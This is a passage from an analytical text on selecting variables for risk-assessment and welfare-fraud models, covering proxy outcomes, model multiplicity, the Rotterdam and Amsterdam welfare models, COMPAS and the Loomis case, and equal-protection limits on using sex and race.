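The covariance, Cov, is positive if, among people with the same X, those whose scores Z raises tend to have more of the true outcome. The first term, E[D²], is the improvement in predicting the proxy and is never negative. When the proxy is the true outcome, the average covariance also equals E[D²], so the total is −E[D²] and the error falls. When the covariance is zero or negative, the error rises unless Z changes nobody's score. A positive covariance reduces the error only if it exceeds half of E[D²] on average.

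For a single variable Z that enters the model linearly, the theorem gives a simpler test, the opposite-signs condition. Z is better left out if, among people with the same X, it is associated with more of the proxy but less of the true outcome, or the reverse. The same applies if Z has no association with the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove that extra variables do no harm when the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random error unrelated to the variables, so the usual advice to include everything is right in that case.

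### Arrests in one county and patients in one hospital

The first case study uses 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted rearrest from age and the number of past arrests. The other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knows which of these people went on to commit crimes, so the researchers simulated it. They gave each person a chance p of offending, using the formula

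ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ

where Z is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 elsewhere. The number ρ (rho) is the assumed link between district and crime among people of the same age and arrest record. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, p is 43% in an ordinary district. In a heavily policed one it is 31% if ρ is −0.5 and 55% if ρ is 0.5.

The shorter model ranked the simulated offenders better when ρ was negative, and the longer one ranked them better when ρ was sufficiently positive. The right choice for these files therefore depends on ρ, which the files do not contain. The study doesn't estimate ρ either, so it is not evidence that American courts should leave neighbourhood out of their risk assessments.

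The second case study has a measure of the true outcome. It uses the data that Obermeyer's team released, a synthetic version of their hospital records that protects patients' privacy. The researchers compared two models that predicted the next year's medical costs. One used all 150 variables, and the other used the 128 that describe current health, leaving out past costs, age, sex and race. The researchers counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic conditions in the following year. The model with 128 variables found more of these high-need patients however many places the programme had, and it also selected more Black patients.

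That is good evidence that the problem can occur outside a thought experiment. It doesn't show which of the 22 omitted variables caused the problem, because past costs and personal characteristics were left out together. If a hospital can predict illness directly, doing so is better than leaving variables out.

A developer can calculate how Z relates to the proxy but usually not how it relates to the true outcome. The example of Ray and Colin depends on the assumption that similar people offend equally often in both areas. If the average in Ray's area were 12 offences instead of six, his estimate would be eight, the same as Colin's, and with a still higher average he would be the riskier of the two. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample, or simulating it under a range of plausible assumptions. They advise particular caution with variables that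 have no obvious direct bearing on the risk. Their advice is sensible, but following it requires arguing about causes, which the purely predictive approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

### An admissions test with a known bias

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues do not say how to find the variables to remove. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, propose starting instead with a list of things that experts think relevant. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had each scored from 4 to 20, and treated those scores as the truth. They then created biased scores by adding points for men and subtracting points for women, by an average of up to 2.5 points in each direction.

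One set of models used about 1,000 numbers per application, mostly from software that converts text into numbers without labelling what they mean. Another used 396 measures that the researchers drew up with admissions staff, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of references. A language model scored the applications on these measures. A third, "kitchen sink" set used both the numbers and the measures.

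The unlabelled numbers predicted an applicant's gender almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender, the AUC was still 0.81. When trained on the most biased scores, models using only the unlabelled numbers put almost no women in the top 20%. Models that included the unlabelled numbers, either alone or in the kitchen-sink model, predicted the biased scores better, but models using only the 396 measures predicted the original scores better and selected the strongest group of applicants at every level of bias.

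The expert list had an advantage because the staff who helped write it work for the programme whose scores the study treated as correct. The researchers also simulated the bias and made it depend only on gender. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that a model can still give bad weights to well-chosen variables. For example, if women do more public service and past scores were unfair to women, a model may learn to undervalue public service.

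### Many models that are equally accurate

Suppose the county builds a second checklist that replaces "under 23" with "has moved house in the past year". Each version flags 20 people, with ten false positives and ten false negatives. But only 14 people are on both lists, so whether the other six on each list are flagged depends on which version the developer chooses. This is an example of model multiplicity, in which several models are about equally accurate but score individuals differently.

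Similarly accurate models can disagree about many people in criminal justice, where models make many mistakes. When two yes-or-no models disagree about a person, one of them must be wrong, so two models that are each wrong about a third of people could disagree about as many as two-thirds. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measured the actual disagreement in eight datasets on rearrest and missed hearings. They found the most accurate model that adds up weighted variables, then searched for rival models whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher.

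In a dataset of people scored by COMPAS, one such rival gave 17% of people a different prediction from the best model, and at least one rival did so for 44%. Across the eight datasets, this second share ranged from 4% to 53%. It can also differ between groups. When the outcome was a violent rearrest, it was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people.

Equally accurate models can also give very different weights to the same variable. In the COMPAS data, the best model predicted that one person would be rearrested, while another model with the same error rate of 32.7% predicted that they would not. The best model gave being 25 or younger a weight of only 0.5, compared with its largest weight of 16.6, while the other model gave it 10.3. The low weight in the best model therefore doesn't show that youth hardly matters, because the choice between the two models was arbitrary.

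*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) shows that multiplicity also affects tools that give percentages. In a 2018 Iowa case, *State v. Gordon*, one tool rated the defendant "high risk" for another sexual offence and a second rated him "average risk". Part of the difference may come from the labels, because one tool has three categories and the other has five.

The problem is milder in RisCanvi. Singh and Castillo collected 78 points-based models that were within about one percentage point of the best and had similar gaps in error rates between groups. On average, two of these models agreed on the classification of 91% of people. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people, and most of the rest had scores close to the cut point. However, the weights varied widely from model to model.

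Part of the difference from the COMPAS result comes from the method. Marx and colleagues searched for any model that would change a given person's prediction. When they compared only 1,100 models from a standard statistical package, the share of people affected fell from 44% to 10%. Singh and Castillo worked from a limited collection of models, so a full search might have found more disagreement. They also allowed only models in which progress in prison could never raise a person's score, which may have made the models more alike.

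### Choosing between near-ties

When two models are equally accurate, the developer can choose the one that costs less to run, is easier to explain or treats groups more evenly. Even a second criterion may leave more than one model to choose from. Marx and colleagues looked for models with the smallest gap in accuracy between African Americans and everyone else, and still had 102 that were nearly equal in both overall accuracy and the size of that gap.

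Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with their ordinary points models, this reduced the false positive rate from 43.0% to 27.8% and raised the false negative rate from 17.0% to 31.1%. Among the 1,881 people in the test, it wrongly flagged about 200 fewer people and missed about 75 more reoffenders. Overall accuracy rose from 64.6% to 71.2%.

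Some of that improvement reflects the training records. People released recently could be included only if they had already reoffended, so about 55% of the training cases were reoffenders, compared with 29% of the test cases. The models therefore tended to predict too much reoffending, and any rule that lowered scores would have helped. The principle also depends on what the score is for. Singh and Castillo defend it for punishment, but a hospital that gave each patient the lowest of 78 scores would resolve every doubt by withholding care.

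When models with different variables predict almost equally well, the common defence that accuracy requires a controversial variable is weaker. A reviewer can test this defence by asking the developer to build the best model they can without the variable and compare the two models' errors on people whose data were not used to build either. If the difference is no larger than chance would produce, the developer needs another reason to keep the variable. If the difference is large and the outcome is sound, leaving the variable out means accepting a known number of extra mistakes.

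## Selecting variables by hand on stated values, and the positions in between

A developer can also work in the opposite order, first deciding which facts an agency may fairly hold against someone and then testing which of them predict the outcome. A Dutch committee took the first step in 2023 for a boosted model that Rotterdam had used from 2017 to 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to re-examine. Algorithm Audit, a foundation that advises on such systems, asked the committee's five members, including an ombudsman, a city alderman and two academics, to judge 17 of the model's variables one at a time.

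In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* ("risk profiling for welfare re-examination"), the committee of El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) accepted six of the seventeen variables, including age, missed appointments with the city, and whether the person lives with a partner or housemate. It rejected the other eleven, including postcode, sex, low literacy, ADHD, number of children, assertiveness and "professional appearance".

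These verdicts depend on what the city does with the score. The committee assumed the score would lead to a strict check that recipients find stressful, and it would allow more variables if the city were offering help. People who read poorly are more likely to make mistakes on a benefit form, so low literacy justifies offering them help but not treating them with suspicion.

### Six tests for a variable

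Most arguments about whether a variable is acceptable are about a few questions. The table gives rough answers to these questions for five variables that developers of criminal justice tools often consider.

| Item | Did the person choose it? | Can it change? | Could it cause reoffending? | Is it private? | Do records agree? | Is it about the person? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior convictions | Mostly | No | Arguably | No | Mostly | Yes |
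| Age | No | Only with time | Arguably | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unemployment | Sometimes | Yes | Plausibly | Somewhat | They date quickly | Yes |
| A parent's arrest | No | No | Arguably | Yes | Often rests on memory | No |
| "Antisocial attitudes" | Partly | Yes | Weak evidence | Yes | No | Yes |

**Choice.** Luck egalitarian philosophers hold that people should answer for their choices but not for circumstances they never chose. This principle would allow a tool to use prior convictions but not a parent's arrest. It would also rule out age, but El Aazani and colleagues accepted age, noting that cities already exempt people over pension age from re-examination. They also pointed out that people can choose where they live in principle but often not in practice. For these reasons they declined to make choice a general rule for selecting variables.

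Whether a person can change a variable is separate from whether they chose it. A conviction usually follows from a choice, but nobody can undo it, whereas someone who lost a job through no fault of their own may find another. The ability to change a variable matters most when a tool scores the same person repeatedly. A prisoner whose score depends only on age and past crimes can do nothing to lower it.

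**Cause.** Losing a job might lead someone to steal. But they might also have lost the job because they were jailed, in which case unemployment partly repeats information already in the criminal record. The Rotterdam committee asked only for a reasonable connection with the purpose of the check, not proof of cause. A missed appointment with the city meets this standard because it suggests the person isn't cooperating.

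**Privacy.** COMPAS, the commercial tool in the Loomis case, comes with a questionnaire that includes a question about using hard drugs as a juvenile. The state perhaps should not collect this information, even if it is accurate. Scoring visits to a psychologist, which Rotterdam recorded, could also discourage people from going.

Variables that depend on an assessor's judgement can be unreliable. The Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R) is a checklist of 54 equally weighted items that courts in several American states have seen at sentencing. Karp (2023), in *What Even Is a Criminal Attitude?*, cites a Pennsylvania study in which assessors agreed 72% of the time on whether a person was "unfavorable toward convention" and 63% of the time on whether they were "supportive of crime", both below the 80% that the state's parole board regarded as the minimum. Rotterdam's "assertiveness" variable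 has the same weakness. The city also reduced officials' free-text notes to a yes-or-no variable for whether a note existed, discarding what they wrote.

Ohio's tool adds a point if a person's parents have a criminal record, and Idaho's version of the LSI-R also counts a sibling's or spouse's record. Karp calls counting relatives' records kin punishment and argues that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection forbids it at every stage of a criminal case. The COMPAS questionnaire also covers whether a person's friends or relatives have been victims of crime.

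No item in the table passes every test. Prior convictions come closest, which helps explain why nearly every criminal justice tool uses them. A developer still has to decide which failures should rule an item out, and people disagree about that.

### What the public thinks of COMPAS questions

For *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues surveyed 576 Americans in late 2017. Of these, 196 were experienced workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and a survey firm recruited the other 380 to resemble the national population. The researchers told them that judges in Broward County, Florida, were using a program to help decide who gets bail. They then described ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire, with a sample question for each, and asked respondents to rate the fairness of using each kind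 from 1 to 7. These are the Mechanical Turk workers' answers, excluding midpoint ratings.

| Information | Fair | Unfair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Criminal attitudes | 40% | 51% |
| Neighbourhood safety | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
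| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

A majority thought five of the ten items were unfair, though none of the ten is a protected characteristic such as race. Respondents came close to general agreement only on the top two. The nationally representative group ranked the items in much the same order, but its members disagreed with each other more.

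To find out why people disagreed, the researchers also asked everyone to rate each item on eight properties. Four resemble tests in the table of criteria: whether a person can change the item by choice, whether it can cause them to breach bail, whether it is private and whether anyone can assess it reliably. The others were:

- whether the item is relevant to the decision
- whether using it could create a vicious cycle
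- whether using it could harm legally protected groups
- whether membership of such a group could cause it

Counting friends' criminal records could create a vicious cycle. If people whose friends have records go to prison for longer, more people end up with friends who have been to prison.

A logistic regression then predicted each verdict of "fair" or "unfair" from the same person's eight ratings. It was right 88% of the time for the Mechanical Turk workers and 87% for the other group. Always guessing "fair" would have been right for about 57% of the workers' answers. Relevance had the largest effect. Each extra point on its seven-point scale multiplied the odds of a "fair" verdict by 2.47, compared with 1.29 for causing the outcome, 1.27 for reliability and 1.18 for choice. The two properties about protected groups had no statistically significant effect.

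Because one formula worked for most people, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that respondents reasoned alike and disagreed mainly about the facts, especially about causes. For example, two people applying the same principle may judge a variable differently because only one of them thinks bad neighbourhoods lead to crime. If this conclusion is right, better evidence about causes would settle many disputes over variables.

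That hope seems too optimistic. "Relevant for making this decision" is close in meaning to "fair to use for this decision", so part of the formula's success may come from asking nearly the same question twice. People may also call an item irrelevant because they dislike it. The researchers checked that asking about fairness barely changed people's ratings of the properties, but this check can't separate two ideas that respondents already treat as one.

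The bail scenario was also partly unrealistic. According to Karp's reading of the COMPAS manual, attitudes and associates feed into separate scales of a person's "needs", not into the bail score. So although the survey is good evidence of what people think of such items, it is poor evidence that they would reject the actual COMPAS bail score.

An agency that wants to use opinions like these has to turn them into a list. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) sets out three questions from Grgić-Hlača's related work. Is the variable fair in itself? Would it be fair if it made the tool more accurate? Would it be fair even if it widened the gap between groups? For any of the three, let D be everybody asked and Dᵢ the people who accept variable i. The fairness of a list of k variables is then the share of people who accept all of them:

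|D₁ ∩ D₂ ∩ … ∩ Dₖ| ÷ |D|

This share falls quickly as the list grows. In the Broward County survey, between 57% and 68% of the Mechanical Turk workers must have accepted all of the top three items. Adding job and housing stability, which 62% accepted on its own, lowers the possible range to 19–62%.

The people who answer such surveys are rarely the people a tool will score. A study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* found that people who don't receive benefits overestimate how far recipients trust AI in welfare decisions, even when the researchers paid them to guess accurately. An agency therefore can't assume that a national poll reflects the views of claimants or defendants. Ordinary people also raise concerns that the law doesn't cover. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people without AI expertise which characteristics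 mattered in judging whether a credit-rating model was fair. The participants' answers went well beyond the legally protected characteristics.

### Attitude questions and the First Amendment

Attitude items have poor reliability, but Karp's main objection to them is legal. It starts from the 1992 case *Dawson v. Delaware*, in which prosecutors told the jury that David Dawson, a convicted murderer, belonged to the Aryan Brotherhood, a white racist prison gang. They didn't connect the gang to the killing, and the victim was also white. The US Supreme Court overturned the death sentence because the evidence showed only Dawson's abstract beliefs, which the First Amendment protects.

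Karp reads the case as requiring a link between a belief and the matter the court is deciding. A general risk assessment tool can't establish that link, because a forger and a rapist answer the same questions. The COMPAS questionnaire includes an item on how far people agree that "the law doesn't help average people", and an Arizona questionnaire from 1999 includes one on whether tattoos are acceptable. Karp proposes that developers imagine a judge announcing in court that the sentence depended partly on the answer to an item, and leave that item out of tools used at sentencing if an appeal court would object to the statement.

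Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores as one factor among several. Karp argues that this reasoning might answer an equal protection complaint but can't justify using attitude items, because *Dawson* bars judges from considering irrelevant beliefs at sentencing, whatever else they consider.

The weak point in the argument is that *Dawson* did not rule out evidence of beliefs that show future danger. In 1997 a federal appeals court allowed evidence of membership of the same gang, because prosecutors had also shown that the gang was violent. A developer could argue that a statistical link with reoffending also shows future danger. Karp replies that any opinion or taste that correlated with crime would then be admissible, including support for a politician or a fondness for dance music. This reply is strong for tattoos but weaker for another COMPAS statement, about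 not hesitating to hit or threaten people who hurt one's friends, which Karp accepts is closer to a description of behaviour. *Dawson* also concerned sentencing, so it doesn't directly settle what a court may ask at a bail hearing.

Leaving attitudes out seems to reduce accuracy very little. Karp reports an AUC of 0.57 for the COMPAS "criminal thinking" scale in two large studies, and the same figure for the LSI-R's attitude section in Hawaii. The two tools also don't measure the same thing. In one sample, COMPAS rated 37% of people "high" on criminal thinking and the LSI-R rated 9% high, and fewer than half of those who scored high on one scale did so on the other. In the Pennsylvania study of the LSI-R, only eight of the tool's 54 items were associated with reoffending, and a version with just those eight was more accurate.

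Karp would keep attitudes and relationships in the written report that a judge reads, and stop turning them into numbers. The judge could then see what a defendant said, but could still hold the defendant's opinion about tattoos against them without admitting it.

### Designs between prediction and values

Few developers follow either policy strictly. The designs in between differ in how much the computer decides.

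The smallest departure from pure prediction is a list of banned variables, which prevents only the uses that someone thought of in advance. Rotterdam's model used 315 variables but not race, ethnicity or place of birth. The city's director of income said it had tried to remove variables that could stand in for ethnicity, though some remained, according to an article from the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and found that it gave higher scores to parents, young people, women and people with money problems, even though money problems are a reason to need welfare.

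A fairness penalty works on the results instead of the inputs. The developer chooses a gap between groups, such as the difference in their false positive rates, and has the computer minimise

prediction error + μ × gap

where μ (mu) sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to narrow the gap. Suppose one model has an error of 0.128 and a gap of 12 percentage points, and another has an error of 0.131 and a gap of 4 points. With μ at 0.02, the totals are 0.1304 and 0.1318, so the more accurate model wins. With μ at 0.05, they are 0.134 and 0.133, and the more even model wins. The data can't determine μ, which is a price that somebody has to set. A constraint is similar but fixes a maximum gap, say 5 points, and takes the most accurate model within it.

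A related method identifies the variables that make a model treat groups differently. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) tested two ways of correcting for such variables on a synthetic dataset and eight real ones. Both made the models' decision processes and results fairer by the paper's measures, but slightly reduced their performance.

With an approved list, people choose the candidate variables and the computer fits the weights. El Aazani and colleagues describe this as one of two routes. In both, a panel first removes from the database the variables the city may not use. Then either a simple statistical method or a human expert builds a profile from the rest, and an expert checks the result. The committee ruled out boosting of the kind Rotterdam used, because the city could only tell people how many decision trees had selected them for their age and how many for their housing.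 It prefers methods such as logistic regression, which let the city tell people by letter which age range and living arrangement led to their selection.

In the fully manual approach, people choose both the items and the points. The LSI-R is close to this, with one point for each item. The PSA looks similar, but Karp notes that its developers tested hundreds of factors and kept the nine that predicted best. A short form can therefore come from selection by hand or by predictive power, and a reviewer has to ask how each item was chosen.

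| Design | Accuracy on the recorded outcome | Transparency | Contestability | Who exercises judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction with banned variables | Often close to the best available | Low with boosting, better with a short formula | People can object to a banned item but have little to say about the rest | Whoever writes the ban, then the data scientist |
| Fairness penalty or constraint | Some loss, which grows with the penalty | Lower, because the penalty can alter every weight | Groups can challenge the gap, individuals hardly anything | Whoever picks the groups, the gap and μ |
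| Approved list, fitted weights | Depends on what the panel strikes out | High if the list is short | People can dispute each variable and the reason for it | The panel for variables, the data for weights |
| Hand-built checklist | Varies from competitive to poor | Highest | People can dispute every item and every point | The developer or panel throughout |

A city can also combine designs. El Aazani and colleagues recommend running expert and statistical profiles side by side, changing them periodically, and always selecting some people at random. Random checks show how often mistakes occur among people no profile would pick. The committee would also apply stricter standards when a computer picks the variables than when experts do. This difference is hard to justify fully, because the committee acknowledges that hand-made profiles can discriminate too and that experts usually rely on statistics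 to defend their choices.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam combined an approved list of variables, fitted weights and a correction for fairness, and published far more about the attempt than most cities do. From 2019 it developed Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find mistakes in a larger share of its investigations. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong, according to the city's figures.

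Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city chose the 15 variables in its final model, which included past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcode. It consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, and responded to its comments by using fewer variables and dropping age. The council still wanted the project stopped, and wrote in March 2022 that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

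The model was an explainable boosting machine, a form of boosting that lets staff see how much each variable adds to a score. It learned from 3,400 past investigations and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first version:

| Share of people | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
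| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Under the model, non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants fared worse on the last. The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Although nationality was not one of the model's 15 variables, non-Dutch applicants fared about 30% worse than Dutch ones on that measure, and people with a non-Western nationality fared almost twice as badly as those with a Western one.

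The city then reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. Suppose that 40 of 100 Western files and 60 of 100 non-Western files needed investigation. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups have about 50. The remaining files get the opposite weights, 0.83 for Western and 1.25 for non-Western, which keeps each group's total at about 100. The model is then trained on data in which neither group needs investigation more often. Reweighting nearly removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the chosen measure. Some gaps grew on other measures, including one the city had not examined, between full-time parents and everybody else.

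Before the pilot, the city stated in its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, that the model was better than staff at judging which applications to investigate and treated groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic. The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in 2023. Sources differ on the months and on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel. The model flagged more people than the city had intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants now did worse than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the first version's errors. In November 2023 the city stopped the project, which had cost roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 for consultants.

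The model flagged too many people, probably because its cut point of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the training cases needed investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut point would have fixed the excess flags, but finds the reversal harder to explain. Some of it may be due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, women would be about 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the gap of about 2 percentage points would have a margin of error of 3 points. The same 22% difference would be stronger evidence if the error rates were higher.

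*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) used simulations to study reweighting and concluded that it suits cases where a model flags one group too often and another too seldom, and the aim is to flag both at the same rate. In other cases it can do harm, mostly to small groups in which the outcome is more common. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this harm, so the paper advises checking each group's error rates before and after reweighting. In Amsterdam, the groups to check would have included parents.

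Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants, according to the city's analysis. Nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias as the data scientists had tried to correct the model's. Smart Check shows that choosing variables carefully does not guarantee even results across groups, but it does not show that the old process was fairer.

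### Objections to choosing by hand

Selecting variables by hand can make a tool less accurate, as critics say, but the eight-item LSI-R suggests that it doesn't always, and near-ties in accuracy are common. Age, however, is often a strong predictor, and a county that removes it on principle may make more mistakes. A county that has measured this loss of accuracy can still defend leaving age out.

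A second complaint is that a panel's "values" may be its members' own preferences. The Dutch cases support this, since the Rotterdam committee accepted age as a variable and Amsterdam dropped it after hearing from a council that includes benefit recipients. *Algorithmic Fairness* warns that the people who rate variables may bring their own prejudices. Asking more people doesn't remove the danger, because a majority can approve an item that mainly burdens a minority. The best reply is that a written list lets people see and dispute these preferences, while a data scientist's preferences are harder to find.

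Variables that look fair can also produce unequal results. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) kept only variables with little correlation to a protected characteristic, then added the characteristic itself and varied its weight. With the weight at zero, the model's decision process passed the paper's fairness test, but the groups still received favourable decisions at different rates because the data were biased. Supporters of hand selection can answer that they promise acceptable reasons, not equal results. This position is coherent if the agency doesn't advertise the tool as unbiased, but the agency still has to measure the results.

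Some critics reject any list of variables, however it is chosen. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls on states to prohibit risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security. On this view, better variables only make an illegitimate practice look respectable. A ban would prevent the harms of a model like Rotterdam's, but officials with limited time would still have to choose whom to investigate. Random selection avoids profiling, but if a profile works at all, selecting at random means investigating more blameless people for each mistake found.

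A reviewer can test a hand-made list by applying its stated reasons to every item. If the panel removed a parent's arrest because people don't choose their parents, it needs a further reason to keep age, which people don't choose either. If it rejected "assertiveness" as subjective, it should also ask how consistently clerks record missed appointments. The reviewer can also give the same candidate variables to a second panel that hasn't seen the first panel's answers. If the panels disagree about a variable, both should see who would move across the cut point if it were removed.

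## Race, sex and the variables that stand in for them

Suppose the invented county also wants to predict new arrests. Its files include 800 men and 200 women who all have the same record. Police rearrested 320 of the men (40%) and 40 of the women (20%). A tool that ignores sex gives all 1,000 people the same risk, 36%. That is 4 percentage points too low for the men and 16 too high for the women. The estimate is further off for women because most of the people in the average are men. If "high risk" starts at 30%, the tool flags all 200 women, 160 of whom were not rearrested.

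A tool that uses sex gives the men 40% and the women 20%. Both numbers are now right, but the tool flags every man and no woman, although their records are identical. The county must choose between scores that mean the same risk for both sexes and equal scores for identical records. Collecting more files would not help, because the example already assumes that the rates are exact.

The same arithmetic applies to race. Race and sex are both protected characteristics, meaning the law restricts their use in decisions. Yet developers who would never use race as a variable often use sex, and federal prisons have separate scales for men and women.

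### The accuracy argument in Loomis

A Wisconsin judge refused Eric Loomis probation partly because of his high COMPAS scores. Loomis argued that using a score that takes sex into account violates a defendant's right to due process. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected that argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

Because COMPAS's formula was a trade secret, Loomis and the state could not agree on how it used sex. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor. The state said that men and women got the same assessment, and that COMPAS then compared each person with a reference group of their own sex.

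These two methods would have opposite effects. If being male is a risk factor, a man scores higher than a woman who gives the same answers. But if COMPAS ranks people against their own sex, and women's raw scores tend to be lower, a woman with Loomis's answers would rank higher among women than he did among men, so her score would be higher than his. On the state's account, the use of sex may have helped him.

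The court did not decide which account was right. It held that a tool that ignores sex will misclassify both men and women, so using sex makes the scores more accurate, which benefits defendants as well as the justice system. It also found that Loomis had not shown that the judge actually relied on his sex. The accuracy argument makes sense if sex is a risk factor. It is weaker on the state's account, because an 8 out of 10 would then mean a lower chance of reoffending for a woman than for a man. A judge who didn't know that would overestimate the woman's risk, which is the error the court wanted to avoid.

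The ruling does not let judges use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also requires reports that contain a score to warn the judge that some studies question whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

### Equal protection and Starr's critique

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin noted that Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, which would have been harder to answer. Under the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, a government that classifies people by race must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few policies pass that test. A classification by sex must be substantially related to an important aim, while one by age or income usually needs only a rational reason.

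Loomis did cite an equal protection case, *Craig v. Boren* (1976). Oklahoma let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. The state pointed out that police had arrested about 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of women. The US Supreme Court struck the law down because "loose-fitting generalities" about groups did not justify treating individuals differently, even when statistics supported those generalities.

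The law professor Sonja Starr (2014) applies this reasoning to sentencing in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*. Starr argues that tools that score sex, or signs of poverty such as unemployment, are unconstitutional and bad policy. An accurate average doesn't justify them, because the doctrine forbids treating a person according to the average for their sex. Starr also doubts that the tools are very informative about any individual or that they predict better than judges do.

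A defender of the tools could reply that the Oklahoma law had a much worse fit. It restricted every young man because of the 2% whom police arrested, whereas in the county's files 40% of the men were rearrested. Judges also consider more than the score. The legal scholar Melissa Hamilton, whom the Wisconsin court quoted, thinks ignoring sex when predicting reoffending is itself unjust.

Accuracy alone can't justify using sex, because it would also justify using race whenever race improved the predictions. Anyone who accepts using sex but not race needs a further reason, such as the history of racial discrimination or a belief that arrest records measure offending less fairly across races than across sexes. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, which left the constitutional question open.

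Equal protection law places few limits on variables that merely correlate with race. In general, a neutral rule violates it only if officials chose the rule in order to disadvantage a group.

### Virginia leaves out race and keeps sex

Virginia abolished parole in 1994. *Assessing Risk* explains that the state expected violent offenders to stay in prison longer, so it adopted risk assessment to make room by imprisoning fewer nonviolent offenders. The resulting tool, which judges see for drug and property crimes, does not use race. It uses age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record to identify the quarter of offenders with the lowest risk, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Virginia Sentencing Commission References Wilson Center Work, UVA Colleagues in Annual Report*.

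One argument for leaving race out is that it predicts rearrest largely because it stands in for disadvantages such as poor schools, scarce jobs and heavy policing, and that a court should not punish people for those. The same argument applies to unemployment, which Virginia's tool uses and which can also result from disadvantage.

Age needs a separate defence because it counts for so much. According to The Washington Informer, a defendant under 30 gets 13 points, while someone over 30 who has been to prison at least five times gets nine for that history. The usual defence is that everyone is young once, so an age item burdens everybody at some point in their lives. That may justify some points for youth, but it doesn't help a 19-year-old in prison. The defence fails for sex, because most men would carry the burden of a sex item all their lives.

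Leaving out race did not eliminate racial disparities in sentencing. The Equal Justice Initiative reports research by Megan Stevenson on the Virginia circuits that used the tool most. After the state adopted it, Black defendants there were 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than otherwise equivalent white defendants, and their sentences were 17% longer. These figures do not show the cause. Variables that correlate with race may have given Black defendants higher scores, or judges may have been more lenient towards white defendants with the same scores. Changing the variables would solve only the problem of higher scores.

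### What American lenders may score

A bank can't hold someone's sex or marital status against them when they apply for a car loan, though Virginia scores both when a judge is deciding on a sentence. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars lenders from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. It also requires them to judge married and unmarried applicants by the same standards.

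A statistically sound scoring system may give points for age, provided that applicants aged 62 or over get at least as many as any younger group. If people in their forties get 20 points, a 70-year-old must get at least 20, even if the data support a lower score. A loan officer who decides without a scoring system must not count age directly, but may use it to assess other facts, such as how long an applicant's income will last.

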